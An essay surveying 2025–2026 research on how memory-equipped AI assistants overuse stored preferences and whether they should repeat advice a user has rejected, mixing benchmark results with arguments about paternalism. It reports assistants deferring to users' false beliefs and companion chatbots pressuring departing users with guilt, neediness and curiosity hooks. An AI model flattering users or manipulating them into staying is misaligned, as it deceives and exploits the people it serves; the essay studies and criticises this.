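When a user tells an assistant to stop suggesting a diet, that request should still apply in later conversations. A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software has to save the request and give it to the model again later. Earlier tests of this software mostly measured whether assistants could recall and apply what they had stored. Some newer tests measure whether assistants use memories when they shouldn't, and a few measure what an assistant does after a user rejects a suggestion.

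### How a memory gets into an answer

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how these assistants usually remember their users. Software turns what a user has said into short statements, such as "User is vegetarian", and saves them. ChatGPT can do this after each message, and Claude at the end of a session. In later conversations, the software places the saved statements before the user's question, and the model responds to the whole text. Hidden instructions that outsiders have extracted from such assistants suggest that most supply all the saved statements every time.

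Other systems supply only the memories whose vectors are closest to the question's, much as a video recommender retrieves videos.

Suppose an assistant has stored that a user likes hiking, works as a freelance illustrator and rents a studio. She asks which expenses she can deduct on her tax return. If the software gives the model all three facts, the model may well mention claiming for hiking boots. A system that always fetches the three closest memories would also include hiking, however little it has to do with tax. Requiring a minimum similarity to the question would keep hiking out, but it might also exclude the studio, whose rent she could deduct.

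An assistant can also keep acting on a saved preference after the user has rejected it. Suppose it saved "likes hiking" in January. In May the user says her knee is bad and asks for no more hikes, but when she wants ideas for a weekend in Wales in August, the assistant suggests a hike. The software may never have saved the request from May. It may have saved both statements but retrieved only the one from January, because it searches by similarity and ignores dates. Or it may have given the model both, and the model followed the older one. If she talked about hiking in ten earlier conversations, ten memories may outweigh her single refusal.

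Outdated facts cause similar problems even when the user has not rejected anything. Venkatachary writes that Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left.

### Measuring overuse with OP-Bench

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested assistants for three forms of over-personalisation. They took long conversations involving 20 speakers from an existing dataset, treated each speaker as an assistant's user, and prepared 1,700 test questions.

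- *Irrelevance* (418 questions). A user who often discusses cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, and the answer should not mention cooking. In 100 of these cases, the question looks related to the user's interests but isn't.
- *Repetition* (882 questions). The user asks several different questions about one interest. The score is 1 minus the average similarity between the answers, so varied answers score higher.
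- *Sycophancy* (400 questions). The user states something false, wants support in a moral dispute or refers to a past event that never happened. The assistant should not simply agree.

The researchers combined six language models with four memory systems and compared each combination with the same model without memory. Scores were 26% to 61% lower with memory. The next table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The last column shows how well each system recalled past conversations in a separate test. Higher scores are better in every column.

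| Memory system | Overall OP-Bench score | Score on wholly unrelated questions | Recall of past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 99.9 | – |
| Simple retrieval | 56.0 | 77.6 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 46.3 | 48.2 | 6.1 |
| MemOS | 41.9 | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| MemU | 40.5 | 38.0 | 56.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that more sophisticated memory systems tend to over-personalise more. Good recall isn't the only cause, because Mem0 recalled very little in this test and still over-personalised more than simple retrieval did.

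Part of the gap between assistants with and without memory is inevitable. A model that knows nothing about a user cannot bring up her hobbies, so it will score almost 100 on unrelated questions. The repetition score also penalises some consistency that users want, such as giving a vegetarian five vegetarian dinner ideas. The sycophancy results are harder to attribute to the test design. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false claims in questions fell from 81 without memory to 38 with MemU.

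### Why memories take over an answer

When a language model writes a word, it gives different weights, called attention, to different parts of the preceding text. Hu and colleagues found that, after adjusting for length, models gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the user's question. Attention is an imperfect guide to what caused an answer, but the finding fits the test results.

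Retrieval contributes to the problem. The memory systems fetched many memories even when a question had nothing to do with the user's earlier conversations, but most of these memories had low similarity to the question. When a question looked relevant to those conversations but wasn't, the memories that MemU fetched had an average similarity of about 80%, so a filter based on similarity would have let them through.

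The researchers then tried five ways of processing the retrieved memories before the model answered. Some had the model judge whether each memory was relevant, and others condensed the memories. The methods that helped most raised OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but they often reduced recall, by as much as 8.5%. The methods that preserved recall improved the scores by at most 6.7%. Every combination still scored well below the same model without memory.

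Pulipaka and colleagues found that this trade-off was much starker in their own benchmark of 500 test cases, each with about ten memories. In 200 cases, memories from one part of life could leak into an answer about another, as with hiking and tax. In another 100, the model needed the memories to answer well. Without a similarity requirement, models failed 50% of the leakage cases and 20% of the cases that needed memories. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.6 eliminated leakage, but models then failed 97% of the cases that needed memories.

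Newer models differ widely on this benchmark. With all memories supplied, GPT-5.2 failed 4% of the leakage cases, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 18% and Gemini 3 Pro failed 59.5%. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. However, GPT-5.2's caution also led it to fail 23% of the cases where memory was useful, compared with 2% for Claude Opus 4.5.

These percentages don't show how often leakage happens in ordinary use. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that provoked failures, and failures became 2 to 12 times rarer when they swapped memories at random between cases. They also counted a model as failing a leakage case if any of three answers was bad. A model that gave bad answers 22% of the time, independently, would fail about 53% of the cases.

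### When a preference should count

An assistant also has to decide how much influence a relevant preference should have. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, built a test called RPEval around this decision. For each question, the model must choose one of three uses for a stored preference:

- *Ignore* it. Someone who loves music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help her sleep.
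- Let it *support* the answer. A jazz fan asks what to do in a new city, and a jazz club could be one suggestion among several.
- Let it *dominate* the answer. A vegetarian asks for a recipe.

The test set has 953 human-checked cases. Human participants correctly ignored 86% of the preferences that didn't apply. GPT-5 ignored only 12%, GPT-4.1 28% and DeepSeek-V3 38%, even though their instructions were to judge whether each memory applied. When a question came with several preferences, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, and none of the four models did so more than 6% of the time.

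Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. But they tested only four models, too few to establish a trend, and the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, scored lowest at ignoring a single preference (6%).

Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the wording of a question as evidence about what the user wants. It estimates how likely she would be to phrase the question that way under each possible intention. Suppose she asks for something to help her sleep, and her stored preference suggests an 80% chance that she wants rhythmic music and a 20% chance that she wants calm music. The chance that she would make this request might be only 1% if she wanted rhythmic music and 20% if she wanted calm music. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for rhythmic music and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for calm music, so the probability that she wants calm music is 0.04 ÷ 0.048, or 83%.

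Feng and colleagues report that RP-Reasoner improved the models' judgements of intent by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a collection of bad answers from a large commercial assistant. Because the collection contained only bad answers, the 80% figure doesn't show how often the method would spoil a good one.

*PairPref*, another benchmark from 2026, isolates the same decision by keeping the preference and the request fixed while changing only the situation.

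### Sorting memories under headings

A simpler remedy changes only how the memories are laid out. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still gave the assistant every memory, but grouped them under headings instead of supplying one long list. A language model first assigned each memory to a part of the user's life. In the tax example, hiking might go under "Personal", the freelance work under "Employment" and the studio under "Housing".

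The researchers tried three layouts on seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, using the test cases from PersistBench. Eleven fixed headings reduced leakage by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Letting the sorting model add its own headings, such as "Family", reduced it by 8.8 points, and adding subheadings reduced it by 4.2 points. Flexible headings helped all seven models. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from failing 69% of the leakage cases to 55%.

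The flexible headings also seemed to make useful memories slightly easier to apply, with failures in those cases falling from 23.3% to 20.7%. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.5 reduced leakage much further, from 56.2% to 24.4%, but raised failures in the useful cases to 71.3%. Headings are therefore a modest improvement with little apparent downside, at least for short lists. The test cases contained at most 16 memories, but an assistant might store hundreds over several years.

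Headings barely reduced sycophancy, as the models deferred to users' stored beliefs in about 95% of the cases designed to provoke it, compared with 96.5% without headings. Headings would probably do little for the hiker either, since "likes hiking" and "no more hikes" belong under the same one and neither layout shows which is current.

The tests described so far mostly use invented users and rely on language models to score the answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead had 87 people judge answers based on their own questions and memories. The participants did not consistently prefer the personalised answers and judged heavier personalisation less favourably. Automatic judges were more likely than the participants to favour answers that used memory, so a developer who trained an assistant to score well with such a judge could make over-personalisation worse. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026)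 draws on anonymised records of real people's engagement and scores over-personalisation alongside recommendation.

### Recovering from a rejection within one conversation

OP-Bench, RPEval and the leakage tests measure overuse of memory. None of them tests whether an assistant stops offering something a user has rejected, so an assistant could do well on all of them and still repeat unwanted advice.

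*TRACE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how systems respond to rejection, using 10,000 artificial conversations about restaurants, hotels and attractions in eight American cities. In some turns, the traveller rejects a suggestion and adds a requirement, such as a lower price. The system must then find a suitable alternative among eight candidates.

GPT-5.4 mini, a language model, chose differently after 98.8% of rejections. A method that looked for consensus across many reviews did so after only 26.3%, because one rejection barely changed what the reviews agreed on. A few rejections added to a long viewing history have a similarly small effect.

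The 98.8% result is less impressive than it looks because a method that ranked places by popularity still found a correct alternative 62.6% of the time, so a system could often succeed without making much use of the objection. GPT-5.4 mini also generated the conversations it was tested on, which may have given it an advantage. In an earlier run with a smaller set of places, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered after 81.2% of rejections, while simple retrieval methods reached about 98%. Both the model and the set of places differed between the runs, so the comparison doesn't show why the order reversed.

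The rejection in this test is also easy to handle, because the traveller explains what she wants instead and her objection is still in the conversation when the assistant replies. TRACE therefore shows that a language model can usually adapt at once to a clear rejection, but not whether the same assistant would suggest the rejected hotel again a month later.

### Keeping to a stated dislike

The PrefEval benchmark puts more text between a preference and the question that tests it. In an example from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans. An ordinary answer would recommend jazz clubs, so the assistant has to apply the earlier remark without being reminded of it. The benchmark has 1,000 pairs of preferences and questions. Each preference appears in three forms, in one of which the user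 accepts or rejects options the assistant offered.

After ten turns of unrelated conversation, most models followed the user's preference less than 10% of the time. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The next table shows results for questions about restaurants while travelling, with and without a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences.

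| Model | After 10 turns | After 10 turns, with reminder | After 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 5% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 50% | 98% | 98% |

After ten turns, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences helped a great deal. The models could often find the preference in the conversation but did not use it unless the instructions told them to. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped two of the three models. Even when the reminder works, a user who has to repeat "remember what I don't like" with every question gains little from an assistant's memory.

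In one test, models followed preferences better when users had stated several, even when some of them conflicted. The researchers suspect that repeated mentions drew more attention to preferences in general. An assistant might therefore pay more attention to the tastes of a user who had liked hiking and later rejected it, but it could still follow the old preference.

Newer benchmarks spread preferences over many conversations. In *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), ten simulated users reveal their preferences gradually through the tasks they set their assistants. Some users correct themselves, for instance by asking for the biggest conference of the week and then deciding it would be too crowded. Memory systems that linked related conversations found preferences more precisely than a plain search of old dialogue, but still had difficulty over long periods and across different subjects.

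*Fortunate Recall* (2026) introduces a benchmark that includes preferences users have replaced or withdrawn, as the hiker did. It also shows why engineers may hesitate to delete outdated memories. On an older benchmark, the paper's own memory system lost 6.4 percentage points on questions about updated facts. The paper attributes the loss to the older benchmark, which still required systems to retrieve facts that the paper's system had removed.

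### Rejections that should last across sessions

*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents MemPABench, the test that comes closest to a user repeatedly objecting over several months. It covers preferences about how an assistant behaves, such as whether it asks for confirmation, explains its reasoning or makes contact without being asked. Four simulated users, based on disguised characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and the American version of *The Office*, each go through 99 sessions covering four months of work and private life. They react to what the assistant does, remember earlier irritations and may become more insistent when it repeats a mistake. Each user changes a preference five times in response to events.

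The researchers tested four memory systems with four language models. Systems that retrieved memories by similarity did no better than having no memory. A system that kept its notes in files chose the right behaviour more often, but also applied preferences where they didn't belong. Even when the correct preference was available, the models often reverted to their default behaviour, so saving and retrieving a rejection is not enough to ensure that a model follows it.

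MemPABench doesn't test how an assistant responds to an explicit rejection such as "never message me at weekends". Its simulated users may show displeasure, but the rules block any message that names the setting they want, so the assistant has to infer the preference.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often an assistant repeats a suggestion in later sessions after a user has explicitly rejected it. Such a test would not be hard to build. A simulated user could reject hiking in one session and ask for weekend ideas one, five and twenty sessions later. A second simulated user with the same history but no rejection would show how often the assistant suggests hiking when it hasn't been rejected. The test should also check whether the assistant overreacts, for example by dropping every outdoor activity after the user says "no more hikes".

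### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

A person can also reject the conversation itself by saying goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps (which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot) respond when users try to leave. The study concerns the apps' immediate responses and does not depend on stored memories.

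The researchers first audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional pressure. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used it. This shows that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without pressure, but the audit cannot show whether the other companies designed the pressure or their chatbots learned it from the way people write affectionate characters.

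An experiment with 1,161 American adults then measured the effect of manipulative replies. Participants chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave or continue. In a separate study, 1,137 people each read one of the same replies, except that the neutral one was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

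| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Extra seconds in the chat | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

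All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, but not because they enjoyed it. The hint worked by making people curious. Several of the others made people angry, which led them to write more but not to stay longer, a pattern consistent with reactance. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and many seemed to be answering out of politeness. A company that counted only messages would record both the angry and the polite ones as engagement.

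The hint was the most effective tactic and caused no measurable increase in people's intention to leave the app. A company that relies on complaints and cancellations might therefore notice the crude tactics but miss the most effective one. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

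Participants said goodbye because the experiment required it, so some may not have minded staying. The hint also suggests that there is more information to come, which almost invites a reply. Comparing it with an ordinary friendly question would show how much of the effect came from manipulation. The figures for resentment are based on what people said they would do about a fictional app after reading one message. Someone who gets the same plea every evening might leave sooner than those figures suggest, or might stop noticing it.

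## Ethical arguments about repeating rejected advice

Repeating rejected advice can serve the user, whereas a companion app that pleads with a departing user mainly serves the company. For example, a man might tell an assistant that his chest felt tight on the stairs, then decline its suggestion to see a doctor because he thinks he strained a muscle at the gym. If he mentions a week later that the tightness has come back, should the assistant suggest a doctor again?

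Whether an assistant should repeat advice that a user has rejected depends on how the refusal should be understood. It may be evidence about what is good for the user, which the assistant should weigh with its other evidence. It may be a decision that the assistant must respect, even if the assistant predicts the user's interests better than the user does. Or the assistant may owe the user another attempt, because the stakes are high and the facts have changed.

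Philosophers have long argued about similar cases under the heading of paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as interference with someone against their will, justified by a claim that it will make them better off or protect them from harm.

### A refusal as evidence

On the evidence view, the assistant should aim at the man's good, and his refusal is evidence of what that is because he usually knows his own life best. He knows how the tightness feels and what he would lose by taking a morning off work. But he can be wrong, and an adviser who ignored all other evidence would serve him badly. Any recommender that gives rejections a weight in its formula works this way. It can still take rejections seriously, since a rare signal can deserve a great deal of weight.

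Suppose the returning tightness means a 10% chance of a serious heart problem, a reminder has a 10% chance of persuading him to see a doctor, and missing a heart problem would be 1,000 times as bad as one annoying reminder. The expected benefit of a reminder is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10, compared with a harm of 1 from the annoyance, so the assistant should speak up. But the same calculation applies the next day, so the assistant would remind him daily until the chance that a reminder would work fell below 1%.

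A defender can reply that nagging causes harms the sum leaves out. For example, people may stop mentioning symptoms to an assistant that lectures them. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes the general form of this argument: permitting paternalism may do more harm in the long run than strictly refusing it. Designers could therefore adopt a firm rule against repetition for purely practical reasons. Dworkin, however, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in the work of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, one based on good consequences and the other on the absolute value of free choice. Dworkin holds that the first can support only a presumption against interference, never an absolute ban.

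A harder case for the evidence view is one in which the adviser does what the person wants and still wrongs him. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) imagines Bob, a stroke patient who needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the risks and refuses the operation. His doctor weighs his wishes with everything else that affects his good, concludes that he is better off having his way, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he does not want it. Bob gets what he asked for, but he can reasonably object that the decision was not hers to make.

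If a woman asks a feed to stop showing her weight-loss videos, and it drops them because it predicts that she will no longer watch them, she gets what she asked for only as long as that prediction holds.

### A refusal as a decision

Groll argues instead that Bob's will should be "structurally decisive". His refusal removes considerations of his own good from the doctor's deliberation altogether, rather than outweighing her other reasons for operating. Groll contrasts him with Carl, who needs the same operation but is too confused to understand it. Carl's wishes still matter, because forcing surgery on him might traumatise him, and having some say in his life may be part of his good. His wishes might even decide the outcome, but someone else has to weigh them against the other considerations.

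The best argument for the authority view is that a demand can give me a reason to follow it even when I know that doing so will do no good, whereas a claim I know is false gives me no reason to believe it. A recommender with good data might know better than a user who predicts "I wouldn't enjoy jazz", but better data do not refute the instruction "Stop playing me jazz". In the off-switch game, a system that is certain what a person wants gains nothing by deferring to her. On the authority view, her instruction can still give it a reason to comply.

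Engineers already build both kinds of response: X weighs "not interested" against its other predictions but removes posts with muted words outright.

Van Oosterum calls this approach the "exclusionary strategy" and attributes versions of it to the philosophers Groll, Enoch and Parry. Some versions concern what may motivate the person who interferes, and others concern what can justify the interference. The second kind is easier to apply to software because we only have to check whether predicted benefit can override the refusal, without establishing the assistant's motives.

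The authority view has a problem when the person may not be competent. Arneson describes "soft" paternalism, on which interference is justifiable only if the person's choice was not substantially voluntary. An assistant has little evidence for judging whether a refusal was voluntary. A refusal would lose most of its authority if the assistant could set it aside whenever it suspected that the user was drunk or panicking. But an assistant that could never do so would have to accept a "no" from someone confused by a stroke.

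It is also unclear whether the man with the tight chest has refused only to go to a clinic or has also refused to be advised. Bob's doctor could have operated on him, but an assistant cannot take anyone to a clinic, so the man keeps control of his body however often it reminds him. Groll notes that respecting Bob's refusal is compatible with trying to change his mind. Under the authority view, the assistant must stay silent only if the man has also refused advice, as he would have by saying "don't bring this up again" rather than just "I'm not going". If he did refuse advice, then on a strict reading the assistant may not raise the matter even now that the tightness has returned, which many people will find hard to accept.

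### Trying again

The man rejected the advice because he believed he had strained a muscle. Tightness that returns on the stairs a week later makes that less likely, and a good friend who noticed this would tell him rather than keep quiet out of respect. The decision would still be his, and he could make it again with better information.

The case for repeating rejected advice also depends on the stakes. In *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai describes weighing the harms a person faces if others interfere against the harms he faces if they don't. The man could die if nobody reminds him, while a reminder would only irritate him for a moment.

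Giving someone good reasons can still be disrespectful. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic if it is motivated by distrust of her ability to weigh them, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on decisions that are hers to make. A tenth reminder containing the same facts as the first fits this description well, because repeating facts to someone who has already heard them suggests that he must not have understood them.

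*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a 2017 reply to Tsai, accepts that persuasion can wrong people but argues that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it is contrary to the person's will. On this account, an assistant's cheerful reminders would be wrong if the user had asked for none, even if they conveyed no distrust. Bondy (2024), also replying to Tsai, argues that if persuasion is paternalistic, it interferes with the person's own inquiry. Offering a new fact is easier to defend on that account than pressing the person to reach a particular conclusion.

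Consent could remove much of the problem. Marshall argues in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful* that informed consent can cancel the disrespect in persuading someone, while good consequences may only outweigh it, in which case the persuader may still owe an apology. Marshall is writing about political beliefs, but the distinction also applies to an assistant's advice. When the man first declines, the assistant could ask whether it may mention the doctor again if the tightness returns. If he agrees, he has consented to a later reminder.

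Even when the stakes are high, a duty to repeat rejected advice seems much harder to defend if nothing has changed since the person rejected it. The danger of smoking stays the same from day to day, so a duty based on stakes alone would justify a daily lecture to every smoker who has declined help. For someone like Joanna, the Polish Facebook user with health anxiety, repeated suggestions to see a doctor could also do harm. A change in the facts is therefore a better reason to repeat advice than the size of the danger, although a smaller change should be enough when the danger is great.

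Bengtson and Midtgaard deny that old friends have more licence to insist on their advice. They examine six reasons for thinking paternalism less wrong between intimates, including the friend's better knowledge of the person, and reject them all. If they are right, years of memories can help an assistant give better advice, but do not entitle it to repeat advice the user has rejected.

### When the same person wants both

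Someone who refuses a recommendation may have conflicting wishes. If a man rejects betting videos in January but watches them in March, respecting his wishes could mean either hiding the videos or showing them.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire to watch a betting video, from second-order desires about which of those desires should move us. Notes from Pomona College quote his 1971 account of the unwilling addict, who can say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Frankfurt contrasts the addict with the "wanton", who may have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one moves him. An engagement-based recommender in effect treats every user as a wanton, because it records which desire the user acted on but not which one the user wanted to act on.

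The distinction between System 1 and System 2 in the potato-chip model is similar. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) cites a real example from a study of the film-rental service Quickflix, where the order in which people watched DVDs differed from their queues. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with "considered" ones, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control.

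More behavioural data will not close the gap between what users do and what they want. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, lists six reasons someone might watch a video for twelve seconds. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that large volumes of behavioural data over-represent quick, emotional reactions. Brown concludes that a recommender would have to ask users what they want to want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) makes a similar case, arguing that recommenders often change people's preferences while learning them.

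Many people want help against their own impulses. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them until the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The man who rejected betting videos may have wanted the same kind of help.

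But a second-order desire isn't always the better guide. One can ask why it should have authority unless a third-order desire endorses it, and so on without end. The philosopher Greenspan explains that Frankfurt introduced "wholeheartedness", a clear commitment at the higher level, partly to stop this regress, but many people lack that commitment when they refuse something.

A teenager might reject every video by a gay creator because he is ashamed of wanting to watch them, yet watch them when they appear. The platform's record of him would look the same as its record of the gambler. On reflection, both want to avoid what they reject, but many people would hope that the teenager outgrows this desire and the gambler keeps it. Brown discusses the real case of Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian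 themes. With full control over her recommendations, she might never have seen them. Brown proposes telling users what pattern the system has detected and asking whether they want more of it. That might help an adult, but it could expose the teenager if his parents saw the question on his phone.

A recommender that tried to distinguish the teenager's rejection from the gambler's would be deciding what kind of person each of them should become. It would do better to respect both rejections and make them easy to withdraw in private. The teenager may then take longer to find what he is looking for, but he can still search for it. Easy withdrawal is riskier for the gambler, who might withdraw his rejection at one in the morning after a bad day. When he first rejects betting, the platform could offer to delay any later withdrawal by a day, so that he can decide while calm how to limit his later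 impulses.

### A declined meal kit

Suppose the man asks the same assistant for quick dinner ideas, and it suggests a meal-kit subscription that earns the assistant's provider a commission. He declines. A week later, he says he is tired of cooking.

On the evidence view, his complaint makes him somewhat more likely to accept, so a second offer could be reasonable, but the commission distorts the calculation. If each offer does him 1 unit of harm, whether or not he accepts, and a subscription he welcomes gives him 5 units of benefit, the assistant should repeat the offer only when the chance that he accepts exceeds 20%. If the provider adds a commission worth 20 units to the benefits, the threshold falls to 4%, and he will hear about meal kits far more often than is good for him.

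The authority view gives a simpler answer, since the user has said no. But the usual complaint about paternalism does not apply to an assistant that keeps selling meal kits for the commission, because it is not acting for the user's good. Groll describes Eleanor, who bans trans fats from her company's cafeteria purely for her employees' good, although all of them object. He thinks many people will find this unjustified. If she had banned them to save money, the ban would not have been paternalistic.

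Repeating rejected advice is objectionable because of the role the assistant claims. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and Keeling, 2024) defines such assistants as agents that plan and act on the user's behalf and in line with the user's expectations. An assistant that gives a sales pitch to someone who expects advice misleads that person about whom it works for.

The duty to try again hardly applies to the meal kits, because little is at stake if he cooks pasta instead. A seller can always offer something new, such as 20% off until Sunday, but new information is a reason to raise the matter again only if it bears on why he refused. A discount might qualify if he said the kits were too expensive, but not if he said he likes choosing his own vegetables. The returning chest pain clearly qualifies, because it casts doubt on his only reason for staying at home, his belief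 that he had strained a muscle.

### Lessons from an earlier generation of assistants

Microsoft met a version of this problem with the Office Assistant, an animated helper introduced in Office 97 and best known as a paperclip called Clippy. It offered help with a letter when someone typed a greeting such as "Dear", and it became notorious for interrupting people who did not want it. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and dropped it from Office 2007.

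In 1999 a Microsoft researcher set out twelve principles for software that takes the initiative. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, illustrated them with LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. It estimated the probability p that the user wanted help, then chose between acting, asking and doing nothing, according to which had the highest expected value. The value of acting, for example, is

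p × u(A, G) + (1 − p) × u(A, ¬G),

where u(A, G) is the value of acting when the user wants help and u(A, ¬G) the value of acting when she does not. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | She wants help | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |

With these values, the program should do nothing when p is below 37.5%, ask between 37.5% and 75%, and act above 75%. If she has just refused, another question will annoy her more. Cutting the value of an unwanted question from 0.6 to 0.4 correctly raises the threshold for asking to 50%, but it also lowers the threshold for acting without asking to 67%, which is the wrong response to a refusal. The designer has to lower the value of an unwanted action as well.

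Horvitz wanted LookOut to behave like a "courteous butler". If the user said "no", "not now" or "go away", the animated character nodded and disappeared. If the user did not answer, it made an apologetic gesture and left. LookOut also learned to wait before offering anything, because people preferred a longer delay when they were reading longer messages.

LookOut's behaviour still compares well with that of many products, but it responded the same way to "not now" and "go away", although only the first invites a later offer. The principles call for easy ways to reject help, a memory of recent interactions and continued learning, but none sets how long a refusal should last. This omission matters more for an assistant that remembers its users for years than it did for a program that handled one email at a time.

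### Rules for accepting a refusal

An assistant should ask what a refusal covers when the scope is unclear and the difference matters. One of the people Liu and colleagues interviewed watched horror by day but hated being offered it at night, which no system could infer from a single "no". Asking means putting one more question to someone who has just asked to be left alone, so if a user turns down a meal kit, the assistant can stop offering meal kits without asking. If a man with chest pain refuses an appointment, it is worth asking whether he is refusing only the appointment or the whole subject.

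When an assistant records that a user has rejected advice, it should show the user that record in words they can check, such as "no doctor suggestions for chest tightness unless it returns". All 15 of Liu and colleagues' interviewees wanted to see and correct what a filter was doing. However, anyone who picks up a shared tablet and reads "no betting" can infer that its owner may have a gambling problem. A long list of such entries also gives users one more thing to maintain.

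A refusal should last across sessions until the user changes it, as the Dutch court required for the choice of a feed. But some refusals will become outdated, as a teenager's refusal of jazz might, unless the assistant occasionally shows users their saved refusals without arguing for any change.

Undoing a refusal should be as easy as making it, so that any mistake, even a slip of the thumb, does less harm. But this also makes it easier to reverse a refusal on impulse, so people who refuse gambling suggestions should be able to choose in advance a delay before they can undo that refusal.

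An assistant should repeat rejected advice only if it has a new reason, which it should state. For example, if a man has rejected advice to see a doctor, "The tightness has come back, which makes a strained muscle less likely" gives him something to assess, whereas "Have you thought any more about seeing a doctor?" does not. This rule will fail some people who would have agreed if asked a third time, even without new information. Designers can reduce that loss by having the assistant include its reasons and the warning signs in its first suggestion. If the man has ruled out discussing the subject at all, the assistant should wait for him to mention the symptom, unless he has described an emergency.

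The provider should disclose any commercial interest when the assistant first makes a suggestion, before the user decides. The provider will lose some sales, and disclosure may put people off products that would have suited them, such as meal kits. Disclosure does not justify repeating a suggestion the user has rejected. Legal risk deserves scrutiny as well as commissions, because a company that fears lawsuits has a motive to keep repeating medical warnings long after they have stopped helping anyone.

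### Dropping a suggestion without agreeing

An assistant can accept every refusal without being servile, although doing so may still seem dangerous in some cases. If a man whose chest feels tight on the stairs refuses to see a doctor, the assistant can stop suggesting it and still think that he should go. If he asks whether it now agrees that the tightness is nothing, it should say no and explain why. If he asks for stretches to relieve the tightness, an honest answer has to mention that tightness on the stairs can come from the heart, because stretches alone would imply that a muscle is the likely cause. The assistant isn't pestering him in either case, because he raised the subject.

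Assistants need deliberate training to stop repeating rejected advice without retracting it. The sycophancy scores described earlier show how readily assistants with memory give in to users' false beliefs, and a model that learns to drop advice could easily learn to retract it too. Developers could test the two behaviours separately by checking that an assistant doesn't repeat its advice after a refusal, then asking it directly for its opinion.

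Accepting every "no" is also a much weaker requirement than obeying every order. When users refuse, they withdraw permission or attention, and the assistant complies by doing less. The authority view does not oblige it to agree to a request for help with something harmful, which would require it to do more.

Bob's refusal binds his doctor because the decision mainly concerns Bob. If Bob drove a school bus and had started to black out at the wheel, his refusal to discuss it would not settle the matter, because the children's safety is not his to give up. Emergencies are also an exception. Crushing chest pain at rest is urgent new information, and the assistant should tell him to call an ambulance whatever he said last week.

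The remaining case is a competent adult who has heard the reasons, understands the risk, endangers nobody else and still refuses to go. Some people in his position will die of something that might have been caught after a fourth reminder. Doctors accept the same risk when they let a patient like Bob go home.
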